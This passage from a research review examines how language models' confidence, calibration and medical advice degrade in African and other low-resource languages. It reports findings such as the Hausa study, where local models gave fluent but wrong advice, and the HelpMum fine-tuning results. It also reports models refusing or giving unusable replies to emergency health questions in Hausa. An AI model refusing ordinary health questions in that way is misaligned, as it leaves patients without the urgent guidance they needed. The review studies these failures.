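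Zhou and colleagues then looked for the source of the problem inside the models. A model normally computes its probabilities from its last layer. They applied the same computation to each of LLaMA3's 32 layers and recorded the probability of the model's final answer at each one. Calibration kept improving up to the last layer in English, but in most other languages it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24, and then got worse. They suggest that training dominated by English fits the last layer to English. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model on a different mix of languages.

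For each language, the LACE method averages the layers that are better calibrated than the last one. It cut LLaMA3's average ECE on the knowledge test from 22.4% to 6.0% and raised its AUROC from 64% to 73%. It requires no retraining, only access to the model's layers and some labeled questions in each language.

### Weak confidence or harder questions

A model's confidence may be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in African languages simply because the questions are harder for the model in those languages. Grimbly tested this on AfriMMLU with seven models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The AUROC of the models' confidence was 82% in English and 60% in the African languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages, the English AUROC fell almost to the African-language level.

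But when Grimbly compared questions that were equally difficult in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remained, depending on the method. The models were still less accurate in the African languages on these questions, so the comparison can't fully separate unreliable confidence from harder questions. The distinction matters little for a clinic, because the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy either way.

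### Thresholds set in English

Du and colleagues studied decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each of several options. Software can use these probabilities to pick a tool, for example, or to judge whether a request is harmful. The 25 models had 26 to 57 billion parameters, far more than the models developers adapt for African languages. The researchers tested them on 17 kinds of task in 14 languages, using 25,626 matched items so that each language had the same questions as English. An LLM had translated about a fifth of the non-English items, which made them easier, so the study probably understates the losses outside English.

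Each model's confidence threshold was set to the lowest value at which 95% of its accepted English answers were right. The same threshold was then applied to the other languages.

| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Errors per 1,000 accepted answers, English threshold | Answers accepted when accuracy is restored to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | | | 50 | 85% |
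| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 62 | 79% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 76 | 72% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 87 | 71% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 94 | 62% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 100 | 60% |
| Average of 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 74 | 73% |

Confidence fell only about half as far as accuracy in Swahili, so many wrong answers stayed above the threshold. The models' confidence was also slightly worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones in Swahili, with an AUROC of 85.6% compared with 88.2% for the same items in English.

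A developer can restore 95% accuracy by setting a separate threshold for Swahili, but the model then answers only 62% of the questions. Setting the threshold requires labeled Swahili examples. With 50 examples, accepted answers on the remaining items were 93.5% accurate, up from 90.6% with the English threshold. Accuracy was 94.5% with 200 examples and 94.8% with 500. Most of the gain came from the first 50, which even a small health organization could probably label.

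Temperature scaling can also use the same items to correct the confidence figures. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the model less confident without changing its answers. With 500 items per language, scaling lowered the average ECE outside English from 4.1% to 2.9%, but for the two models built on Qwen3.5, ECE rose from 4.8% to 8.9%.

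The ECE figures in this study are harder to interpret than the threshold results because the comparison between languages depends on how the tasks are combined. When Du and colleagues computed ECE within each kind of task and averaged the results, it was 7.2% in English and 9.5% in Swahili. Pooling all tasks instead gave 5.2% in English and 4.3% in Swahili. Pooling probably lets overconfidence on one task cancel underconfidence on another.

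The mismatch was largest for judgments of harmful requests and toxic text in Swahili, where accuracy fell 11.6 points more than confidence did. Guard models make this kind of judgment, so a guard with a threshold set in English could make many confident mistakes in Swahili.

### The base model and 81 fine-tuning runs

Language explained 60% of the variation in accuracy loss, and the base model explained another 34%. In Tamil, all eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. Of one developer's two models, the one built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.0 points in Tamil and the one built on Gemma 4 lost 3.0.

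Published models also differ in their training data and methods. To isolate the effect of the base model, Du and colleagues did 81 controlled fine-tuning runs, 74 with LoRA and seven that retrained every parameter. Most runs used 24,000 examples. The last column shows how much more accuracy fell than confidence, averaged over the 13 languages.

| Base | Training data | Accuracy lost in Swahili | Accuracy lost in Tamil | Added overconfidence outside English |
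|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | None | 5.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 | English only | 7.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 4 | English and 13 others | 5.8 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.8 | None | 14.6 | 21.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.8 | English only | 11.9 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 | English and 13 others | 10.7 | 14.4 | 1.0 |

The researchers treat differences below 1.5 points in accuracy and 1 point in overconfidence as noise. By that standard, fine-tuning made Gemma 4 less overconfident but did not measurably reduce its accuracy loss. It reduced both in Qwen3.8, but the tuned Qwen3.8 still lost more accuracy than Gemma 4 did before tuning.

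More Swahili data had a limited effect. Replacing 2,000 of the English examples with Swahili ones cut Qwen3.8's loss in Swahili from 11.9 to 9.2 points, and replacing 8,000 cut it to 8.7. Gemma 4 didn't change measurably. Retraining every parameter worked no better than LoRA. A developer who wants a reliable Swahili model should therefore start from a base model that is already good at Swahili, though this advice rests on three large models and mostly one run per setting.

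The base model is less informative about confidence. It explained only 20% of the variation in added overconfidence, and differences between models that shared a base explained about as much (22%). Two developers who start from the same base model can therefore end up with quite different calibration, so each needs to measure it in their own adapted model.

### Before and after instruction tuning

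These runs trained models to choose among options, but a health assistant has to hold a conversation. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest before-and-after test in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*. They instruction-tuned pretrained models on general datasets in high-resource languages, then gave them a knowledge test in 42 languages.

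| Model | Tuning data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | OpenHermes | 32.6% | 37.2% | 5.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tulu 3 | 32.6% | 35.9% | 5.1% | 18.5% | 4.3% |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes | 35.4% | 37.2% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenHermes | 43.1% | 43.9% | 2.3% | 7.1% | 3.2% |

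Confidence rose much more than accuracy, with the largest gap in the smallest model. In Yoruba, which wasn't in the tuning data, confidence rose but accuracy didn't change. A developer can make a model overconfident in a language without training on it, just as Nikkumbh and colleagues weakened refusals in Swahili without Swahili data.

Label smoothing prevented most of the damage with almost no loss of accuracy. Ordinary training pushes the model toward 100% probability for the correct next token. Label smoothing spreads a small share of that target, here 10%, evenly over all tokens, so the model never learns to be completely certain. For Gemma 4, however, Du and colleagues found that training added slightly more overconfidence with label smoothing than without it.

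Other comparisons suggest that instruction tuning often, but not always, harms calibration. Across six pairs of models, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports an average rise of 13.1% in ECE alongside a gain of 3.7% in accuracy. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), tuning made calibration worse in five of eight pairs and better in the other three. Terranova and colleagues found that tuning made the models' probabilities less well calibrated but improved the calibration of the confidence they expressed in words.

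No published study appears to measure calibration before and after adapting a conversational model to an African language. Grimbly tested three models already adapted to African languages, including Lugha-Llama and Jacaranda's AfroLlama. All three scored at or below chance even in English, so assessing their confidence would have been pointless. Buzaaba and colleagues had measured Lugha-Llama above chance on AfriMMLU, so the prompt format may partly explain the low scores.

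### How people respond to confident wording

Even a well-calibrated hedge helps only if the reader takes it as a warning. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested this with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair. Each person saw 30 hard trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

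The researchers also measured how often models were wrong when they used strongly confident wording on a separate multiple-choice test. Multiplying the two rates estimates how often a person would rely on a wrong answer when the model sounds sure. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Language | People relied on strongly worded answers | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Estimated reliance on a wrong answer |
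|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 38% | 25% |
| French | 55% | 63% | 34% |
| German | 62% | 77% | 48% |
| Japanese | 79% | 70% | 55% |

The last column is a rough estimate, because the two rates come from different questions and the participants never saw a full answer. Most of the difference between English and German comes from the model, since people relied on confident German slightly less than on confident English. In Japanese, readers added to the problem because they relied on every kind of wording, including hedges, more than in English. The extra hedges that models use in Japanese therefore gave them little protection.

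Native speakers of different languages also interpret the strength of a phrase differently. When Terranova and colleagues asked people how confident an AI sounded, Japanese speakers rated strongly worded answers as less confident than speakers of the other languages did. This seems at odds with the high reliance that Rathi and colleagues measured in Japanese. The two studies used different phrases and people, but people may also act on a phrase even if they rate it as less certain.

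The reliance experiment included no low-resource languages. Nobody knows how Hausa or Swahili speakers respond to an AI's hedges, and the Japanese results are a reason not to assume that a hedge translated from English will have the same effect.

### Passing uncertain answers to a nurse

A health service could have its model answer the questions it is confident about and pass the rest to a nurse. An underconfident model would pass on many questions it could have answered correctly, while an overconfident one would give patients wrong answers that the nurse never saw.

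Suppose a service performed as well as the models of Du and colleagues and set its confidence threshold so that 95% of its automatic answers were right. It would pass about 150 of every 1,000 English questions to the nurse, and about 385 of every 1,000 Swahili questions. At five minutes each, the English questions would take the nurse 12.5 hours and the Swahili questions 32. Using the English threshold for Swahili would save some of those hours, but nearly twice as many of the automatic answers would be wrong.

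Models that a clinic could run itself would probably do much worse. Grimbly calculated what share of African-language questions a model could answer without exceeding its own error rate in English. The average was 7.6%, and the rest would go to the nurse. The English error rate is not a strict standard, because the largest Qwen2.5 model got 18% of the English questions wrong. The 7.6% is also optimistic, because Grimbly chose each confidence threshold knowing which answers were right. Low accuracy accounts for about half of the shortfall, since the model could handle only 50.8% of the questions even if its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

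Grimbly then recalibrated the models in each language, which cut their ECE in the African languages from 43% to about 5%, but the share of questions they could answer stayed at 7.5%. This kind of recalibration lowers every confidence score but keeps the scores in the same order, so the wrong answers that ranked highest still do. A developer could therefore report excellent calibration for a model whose confidence is almost useless for choosing what the nurse should see. Translating the questions into English first raised accuracy by 9 points and AUROC by 6 in the eight smaller models.

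Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested escalation in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu with models small enough for a phone or laptop. Models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters passed their least confident answers to models of 3 to 4 billion. Selecting answers by confidence worked better than selecting them at random for reading questions and topic classification, but it was little better than chance for questions that needed knowledge and reasoning. On the fifth of those questions where Llama 3.2 1B was most confident, it got 86% wrong, about the same as its overall error rate.

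With a single threshold, escalation rates also differed between languages, by up to 30 points when the small models escalated half of all questions. English questions often had the lowest rate, which is reasonable if the model makes fewer mistakes in English. Hossen and colleagues counted an escalation as useful only if the larger model corrected the answer, but escalating to a nurse could also catch errors that both models make.

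There is little direct evidence on medical questions. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) reports a negative relationship between models' stated confidence and whether their answers to Arabic medical questions were right. If that held for a clinic's model, sending the answers with the lowest stated confidence for review would catch fewer errors than choosing answers at random.

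Even a perfectly calibrated model wouldn't catch every case that needs a nurse, because it could be confident, and right, that most headaches are harmless. For emergencies such as a severe headache late in pregnancy, the service needs a separate rule that applies however confident the model is.

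## Medical answers in Hausa compared with English

Small open models that answer most medical questions correctly in English can fail on the same questions in Hausa. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) scored answers from 2 (correct) to −1 (actively harmful). Five models small enough to run on a clinic's own computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The study used only 12 questions in each language. It tested the models as their developers released them, and none was a Hausa adaptation, so it did not measure the effect of adaptation.

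### Why refusal is the wrong measure

Most health questions are harmless, so the danger is a fluent but wrong answer rather than a failure to refuse. A refusal test can't detect wrong answers because it records only whether the model answered.

Models also seldom refuse such questions. *HealMed* (HealMed Research Team, 2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, reports how often four closed models outright refused open-ended health questions. No model refused more than 0.5% overall, and the highest rate in any language was 2%, for GPT-4o in Zulu.

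Refusal rates can make a model look safer in a low-resource language than it is. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on health questions in 15 languages. When researchers tried to get unsafe medical advice from the three models with medical fine-tuning, the models resisted 62% to 68% of the attempts in Hausa but only 36% or 37% in English. In another test, the researchers told the models to admit when they were unsure of an answer, and the same three did so 28% to 30% of the time in Hausa, compared with 42% to 44% in English. The higher resistance to unsafe requests in Hausa may partly reflect the models' poor Hausa, since the LLM judge sorted answers only into safe and unsafe, and a confused answer can pass as safe.

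Oladimeji and colleagues instead measure correctness drift, the change in clinical accuracy between matched questions that differ only in language:

$$\text{drift} = \text{mean score in Hausa} - \text{mean score in English}$$

For the five small models, the drift is −0.03 − 1.57 = −1.60, on a scale that spans only three points.

### Twelve questions about three diseases

The questions cover malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, which are all common in northern Nigeria. The researchers wrote four questions on each disease in English, and a fluent speaker wrote the Hausa versions.

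| Form of question | What a good answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Gives the right treatment | How to treat malaria |
| Emergency | Sends the patient to care at once | A child with malaria who can't drink |
| Leading question | Rejects a dangerous suggestion | Stopping tuberculosis treatment early |
| Traditional remedy | Recommends effective treatment without dismissing the person | Whether a local preparation is enough for sickle cell disease |

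For each question, the researchers used Nigeria's national guidelines to list a point that a correct answer must make and statements that it must not make. The malaria guidelines, for example, require a test before treatment, recommend an artemisinin-based combination of drugs, and prohibit chloroquine for the most dangerous form of the disease. An answer that recommended chloroquine therefore scored −1 regardless of the rater's opinion, which makes the grading less subjective. However, the paper's reference list still has the edition and year of all three guidelines marked for checking, so it is unclear which versions the researchers used.

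Between the two extremes, an answer scored 1 if it was partly right or vague but not dangerous, and 0 if it was wrong, missing or unintelligible. Two fluent Hausa speakers, neither with clinical qualifications, graded all the answers separately. They also recorded how fluent each answer was, whether it expressed suitable caution and which language it was in.

In the leading question on tuberculosis, a patient feels well after two months of treatment and asks whether it can stop. The standard treatment lasts six months, with isoniazid, rifampicin, pyrazinamide and ethambutol for the first two months, then isoniazid and rifampicin for the other four. Stopping at two months can leave live bacteria in the body and is a major cause of resistance to rifampicin, one of the most important drugs against the disease.

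An answer that tells the patient to finish all six months scores 2. A vague suggestion to be careful would score about 1, and garbled text would score 0. An answer that agrees the patient can stop scores −1.

### How far the scores fell

| Models | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.83 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.83 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedGemma 4B and BioMistral (calculated average) | 1.39 | −0.17 |
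| All five local models | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| Frontier model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The frontier model, one of the most capable available, was a Google model that the researchers accessed online through the Gemini service. They ran the other models locally in compressed form.

The first rater judged 3 of the local models' 60 English answers harmful (5%), compared with 23 of their 60 Hausa answers (38%). The Hausa figure fell to 25% after the researchers settled a disagreement between the raters. Neither rater judged any of the frontier model's answers harmful.

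The local models' average score in Hausa was −0.03. This is practically zero, though Oladimeji and colleagues describe the models as harmful on average. If the 23 answers flagged as harmful each scored −1, between 11 and 21 of the other 37 must have been at least partly right to produce that average. A patient would therefore get some good answers, some useless ones and some dangerous ones.

The models scored lower in Hausa on all three diseases. Sickle cell disease had the highest average in English (1.85) and the lowest in Hausa (−0.30). One of the four Hausa questions about it used *agbo*, a Yoruba word for a herbal remedy, which confused the models. That question can't explain the whole drop, because even if all five answers to it scored −1, the other 15 would average only −0.07.

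Gemma did best on the medical questions in Hausa and Qwen did worst. In earlier tests on low-resource languages, the Gemma family also had the highest refusal rate and the Qwen family the lowest. A model that understands a language better may refuse more reliably and give better advice in it, but two studies that used different questions can't establish this.

### Silent failures and fluent mistakes

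Some models failed in Hausa by producing nothing a patient could use, which Oladimeji and colleagues call silent failure. MedGemma 4B, which Google tuned for medicine, timed out on most questions. BioMistral, another medical model, wrote in a language the raters couldn't identify. Gemma 2 often refused to answer. Llama answered a substantial minority of the Hausa questions in Swahili, which most Hausa speakers don't understand.

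The same problem occurs in Swahili and Zulu. Across the ten models that answered open-ended questions for *HealMed*, 17% of Swahili and 31% of Zulu answers were in the wrong language or mixed two languages. Half of the Swahili and 64% of the Zulu answers had problems with medical terms.

Qwen and Llama gave harmful answers more often in Hausa than in English. These answers are usually more dangerous than gibberish, because a patient may follow confident bad advice but will probably ask someone else if the answer makes no sense.

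A model can give fluent but bad advice because it misreads a word. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) asked GPT-OSS-20B about a rat poison and an insecticide by their common Hausa names. The model treated both as safe to consume because it took the rat poison for a grasshopper and the insecticide for an edible leaf. When asked how farmers grow spaghetti, it also gave planting dates.

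Inuwa-Dutse surveyed 61 people to check how well known these products are. Sixty identified them as toxic, and one didn't recognize them.

These answers came from leading questions designed to make the model fail. Inuwa-Dutse reports that the failures recurred every time but doesn't say how many prompts the test used, so readers can't estimate how often an ordinary user would get such an answer. Lemofouet and colleagues leave out this context when they cite the study in their review, and they describe the model as "deployed in Hausa", although Inuwa-Dutse tested it on a public demonstration website. Still, someone who finds an unfamiliar product at home could easily ask what it is good for.

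### The Dangerous Confidence Rate

Oladimeji and colleagues propose a measure for the errors that people are most likely to act on. The Dangerous Confidence Rate (DCR) is the share of all answers that are wrong, confident and without any hedge:

$$\text{DCR} = \frac{\text{answers that are wrong, confident and unhedged}}{\text{all answers}}$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers and 30 are wrong. If 12 of the wrong answers are gibberish and another 6 advise the patient to check with a nurse, only the remaining 12 count toward the DCR, which is 20% (12 of 60). The plain error rate is 50%.

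The paper presents this rate as one of its main contributions but gives no value for it and does not fully define it. The raters scored caution and fluency but not confidence, and it is unclear whether a partly right answer with a serious omission counts as wrong. The researchers have released the raters' scores, so anyone who settles these points could calculate the rate.

The DCR depends only on the words the patient reads, so it needs no access to the model's parameters. But it is a weak measure on its own, because a model that adds the same warning to every answer would score zero no matter how often it was wrong.

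### Whether a missed emergency counts as harm

A parent might write in Hausa that a child with malaria can no longer drink, and get broken text back from the model. The text contains no bad advice, but the parent doesn't learn that the child needs urgent care. The first rater counted answers like this as harmful and the second didn't. The rating instructions didn't specify how to score them.

The raters gave the same verdict on harm for 82.8% of the answers, which sounds good, but they would have agreed on most of them by chance because few answers were flagged at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

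$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa for harm was only 0.22, with chance agreement at about 78%. Kappa for clinical correctness was 0.70, so the fall in average scores is much better established than the share of harmful answers. The second rater's average for the local models in Hausa was 0.18, not far from the first rater's −0.03.

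The raters disagreed about harm on 22 answers, nearly all of them unintelligible or evasive Hausa replies to emergencies. The researchers then adopted a rule that a reply to an emergency is harmful if it doesn't convey the urgent action, even if it is gibberish, but that gibberish replies to other questions are not harmful. Applying this rule to the 22 answers produced the 25% figure. The researchers acknowledge that they wrote the rule after seeing the disagreement, so it doesn't make the original ratings more reliable.

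The choice of definition may matter even more than the two published percentages suggest. If the raw flags are the first rater's, the agreement figures imply that the second rater flagged only about 4 of the 128 answers, compared with 26 for the first. At most 7% of the local models' Hausa answers would then be harmful by the second rater's standard, compared with 38% by the first's.

Both standards are useful to a clinic, but the failures they identify need different fixes. Preventing dangerous content requires better medical knowledge or a check on the answers. A rule that sends patients with certain symptoms straight to a nurse could prevent missed emergencies. The researchers' scoring rule counts Gemma's refusals in emergencies as harmful, which shows how misleading a refusal test can be.

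Clinical training wouldn't necessarily have prevented the dispute. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians graded answers to questions from Rwandan health workers, and the average kappa between pairs was only 0.32. They used a general five-point scale for each of 11 criteria. The Hausa raters may have agreed better on correctness because the researchers had told them what each answer needed to include.

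### Eight answers from the frontier model

Oladimeji and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the class of model that clinics can run themselves, not in Hausa or the clinical material. They argue that the local models could answer the questions in English and the frontier model could answer them in Hausa.

The second half of this argument depends on very little data. The raters scored 128 answers, of which 120 came from five local models answering 24 questions each and only eight from the frontier model. The researchers had excluded the frontier model's other answers because of errors in the online service. Its average of exactly 1.75 in Hausa means that four of the eight answers were in Hausa, with three scoring 2 and one scoring 1.

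All eight of the frontier model's answers appear to be about tuberculosis. The published averages for malaria and sickle cell disease fit 20 answers in each language, which is the number from the local models alone. The tuberculosis averages (1.67 in English and 0.33 in Hausa) fit 24 answers but not 20. Excluding the frontier model, the tuberculosis average was 1.60 in English and 0.05 in Hausa. The frontier model therefore did much better than the local models on the same four Hausa questions, but there is no evidence of how it would have done on the eight about malaria and sickle cell disease.

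These results show that a model can answer at least some medical questions well in Hausa, but not that frontier models are safe in it. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* checks 276 answers about diabetes from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini against medical guidelines and finds that 10.9% were harmful or contradicted them. A model with that error rate would still have about a 40% chance of giving eight answers in a row without such an error. The error rate was 13.8% in Arabic and 8.0% in English, a difference that could be due to chance, and the share of fully correct answers was about the same in both languages.

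The useless advice results from the combination of model and language, so the conclusion also errs in treating them as competing explanations. For the local models, switching from English to Hausa accounted for almost all of the difference between good and useless advice. Either a better model or an easier language could fix the problem.

Oladimeji and colleagues advise against relying on a non-frontier model for clinical guidance in a language until someone has tested that class of model in that language. This is sensible, but four answers in Hausa are too few to justify exempting frontier models.

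### Larger comparisons in other languages

Bigger studies confirm the general pattern. *HealMed* tested 14 models on 1,000 medical items per language, and two medical experts reviewed every translation. The accuracy figures below come from multiple-choice questions and from tasks in which the model identifies how two medical statements are related. The last column shows an LLM judge's scores for longer written answers.

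| Language | Accuracy compared with English (points) | Written answers scoring below 3 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| English | | 10.3% |
| Thai | −5.9 | 22.8% |
| Swahili | −15.4 | 47.2% |
| Zulu | −28.9 | 59.7% |

The last column is less reliable than the accuracy figures, which don't depend on a judge. The team checked the judge against medical experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, and the judge agreed poorly with them in Japanese. Expert corrections to machine translation shifted accuracy by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. Translation errors can therefore distort a comparison, but they are unlikely to explain a fall as large as the one in Hausa.

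The five closed models' average accuracy was only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six better-resourced languages. This result supports Oladimeji and colleagues' view that the strongest models do much better in lower-resource languages, and it is based on far more data than their eight answers.

The loss was also small in a study of real questions from Rwanda, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers and had experts grade answers to about 500 of them. Four large models scored an average of 0.15 points lower out of 5 in Kinyarwanda than in English. The models still scored higher than local doctors and nurses, though the graders seemed to prefer the models' longer answers. The questions differed between the two languages,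 so the 0.15-point difference is less exact than one calculated from matched pairs.

A model's confidence may not help a clinic identify wrong answers. *Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems* reports that, on medical tasks in English, Chinese, Malay, Thai and Persian, a confidence measure based on the models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance, and sometimes worse than chance.

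### Size, compression and medical training

Unlike the frontier model, the local models in the Hausa study have only 4 to 9 billion parameters and ran in compressed form, and their developers trained them on different data. The researchers didn't vary any of these factors separately. Running the same model with and without compression would have shown the effect of compression, which matters because a clinic can choose a less compressed version more easily than it can buy the hardware for a much larger model.

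Model size alone poorly explains how much accuracy drops in lower-resource languages. In the *HealMed* tests, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B had almost the same overall accuracy, at 65.3% and 65.0%. But Gemma lost 9.7 points in the lower-resource languages, while Qwen, more than twice as large, lost 26.8. In Rwanda, Rutunda and colleagues had to drop Meditron-70B, a large medical model, from the Kinyarwanda comparison because its output was unusable. DeepSeek R1, also an open model, was among the four that did well, but it is far too large to run on a clinic's computer.

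Medical training is another possible cause. MedGemma and BioMistral did no better in Hausa than the general models, and often did worse. Oladimeji and colleagues hypothesize that medical training in English may have narrowed the models' ability in other languages. But they compared the medical models with unrelated general models, not with the base models they were built from, so their results can't show what the medical training changed.

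*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared medical models with their general counterparts in 12 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu and Wolof but not Hausa. MedGemma 4B averaged 42.0%, compared with 37.7% for the general Gemma model of the same size, and scored higher in all 12 languages. At 27 billion parameters, MedGemma scored 64.8% and Gemma 58.8%. Several other medical models did worse than their general counterparts, some by more than 20%. Medical training therefore doesn't always harm performance in other languages, and it is probably not why MedGemma failed in Hausa. But the study used multiple-choice and similar tests, and a model that can pick the right option may still be unable to write an answer.

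Training on medical material in the target languages had a much larger effect. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned MedGemma 4B on translated medical data in all 12 languages, its accuracy rose from 42.0% to 57.3%. The same training raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 43.8% to 62.2%, above the 58.8% of the general 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The training and test questions came from the same collections, which probably raised the scores. The researchers also didn't test whether the tuned models write better or safer advice. Still, a small model's poor medical results in an African language can reflect its training data as well as its size.

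## Adapting open models for health advice where clinicians are scarce

Fine-tuning an open model on health questions can make its advice safer or more dangerous. HelpMum, a Nigerian organization that runs WhatsApp chatbots for mothers, tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on pregnancy and another on vaccination. Physicians flagged half as many serious problems in the pregnancy model's answers as in the original Llama's, but almost three times as many in the vaccination model's.

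### HelpMum's two models

Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) compared each tuned model with the instruction-tuned Llama it started from. They tuned both models using LoRA with the same settings. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100 test questions on each subject, covering topics such as newborn care and vaccine schedules. Two Nigerian physicians, who didn't know which model wrote each answer, rated every answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, safety, fit with African health care, clarity and trustworthiness. They also flagged "critical issues", meaning medical errors, safety concerns and advice that didn't suit the setting.

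| | Pregnancy, original Llama | Pregnancy, tuned | Vaccination, original Llama | Vaccination, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.07 | 4.27 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| Safety rating | 4.12 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.98 |
| Medical errors | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Safety concerns | 8 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Advice unsuited to the setting | 2 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| All critical issues | 14 | 7 | 13 | 38 |

The average rating rose by 4.9% for pregnancy and fell by a similar amount, 5.2%, for vaccination. The number of critical issues fell by 50% for pregnancy, from 14 to 7, but rose by 192% for vaccination, from 13 to 38. With counts this small, the fall could be due to chance, but the rise is much harder to explain that way. The paper doesn't explain how the two physicians' flags were combined, so a problem that both of them noticed may count twice.

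Many of the vaccination model's failures concerned the cold chain, the refrigeration that keeps vaccines usable until injection. One physician noted that the model underestimated the time limits on using a mixed vaccine during a power cut. Yet the physicians gave the two vaccination models almost the same overall preference scores, 4.16 for the tuned model and 4.14 for the original. A developer who looked only at these scores would have missed a fivefold rise in safety concerns.

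The paper never states the language of the questions, but it was almost certainly English, because Ajibade and colleagues list Nigerian Pidgin and local languages as future work. The study therefore varied the training but probably not the language, and it doesn't show how either model would answer a mother who writes in Hausa. Medical tuning doesn't guarantee good answers in Hausa. Five local models did badly in Hausa in the study by Oladimeji and colleagues, and two of them were medical models.

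The two training sets differed in several ways:

| | Pregnancy | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer pairs | Over 36,000 | Over 9,000 |
| Clinician-curated | About 32% | None |
| Written by GPT-4o from web pages | Share not given | About 89% |
| Other source | Logs of HelpMum's pregnancy chatbot | Logs of HelpMum's vaccination chatbot |

A Nigerian doctor compiled the clinician-curated part, a guide to each week of pregnancy. Ajibade and colleagues consider data quality a notable reason for the opposite results. That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because the pregnancy set was also four times as large. Both models went through their data three times, so the pregnancy model had about four times as much training. The subjects differ too. Vaccine advice depends on exact intervals, temperatures and time limits, so small errors matter more than they do in advice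 on diet. The original Llama also scored higher for accuracy on vaccination (4.57) than on pregnancy (4.17), so tuning had less room to raise the vaccination score and more room to lower it.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could separate some of these causes. HelpMum could remove the doctor's guides from the pregnancy data, cut the rest to 9,000 pairs and tune the original Llama on them. If the resulting model still beat the original, neither the size of the dataset nor the lack of clinicians' material would be a good explanation for the vaccination model's decline.

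Both physicians co-authored the paper and work for HelpMum, one as its medical director, although the paper calls them independent. They might have recognized HelpMum's style in the tuned models' answers, since part of the training data came from its chatbots. This gives more reason to doubt the good result than the bad one, because HelpMum's staff had no obvious motive to mark down their own vaccination model.

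### Sixty questions about rabies in Sepedi

In *Exploring Zoonotic Disease Knowledge Through AI*, De Wet, Govender and colleagues tuned two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, in Sepedi, which more than 4.6 million people speak in South Africa. They trained the models on 60 questions and answers about rabies. GPT-4o wrote these in English and translated them, and a native speaker corrected the result. A Sepedi-speaking expert then scored each model's answers to new questions without knowing which model had produced them.

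Untuned GPT-4o scored highest on all five criteria, slightly ahead of its tuned version. Untuned Gemini scored lowest, and tuning improved it markedly. De Wet and colleagues conclude that tuning on a small dataset helps a weak model more than a strong one.

However, the researchers put a summary of key facts about rabies into every prompt for the untuned models, so the experiment compares two ways of supplying those facts rather than tuning with no tuning. GPT-4o had also written the training answers, so it may have had little to learn from them, whereas Gemini was learning from a stronger model. The scores are only a pilot result because the study used a single rater and 60 training examples.

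If a model already writes good Sepedi, putting reliable facts in the prompt may work about as well as tuning it. It is less clear that this would work for the small open models a clinic could run itself, which can often barely write in an African language.

### MAM-AI, an offline assistant for nurse-midwives

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) adapts a small open model through its prompt and added documents, without changing its parameters. The resulting assistant is for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, where many births are attended by nurses who lack midwifery training that meets international standards. It runs entirely on an Android device, so once installed it works offline, and questions about patients stay on the device.

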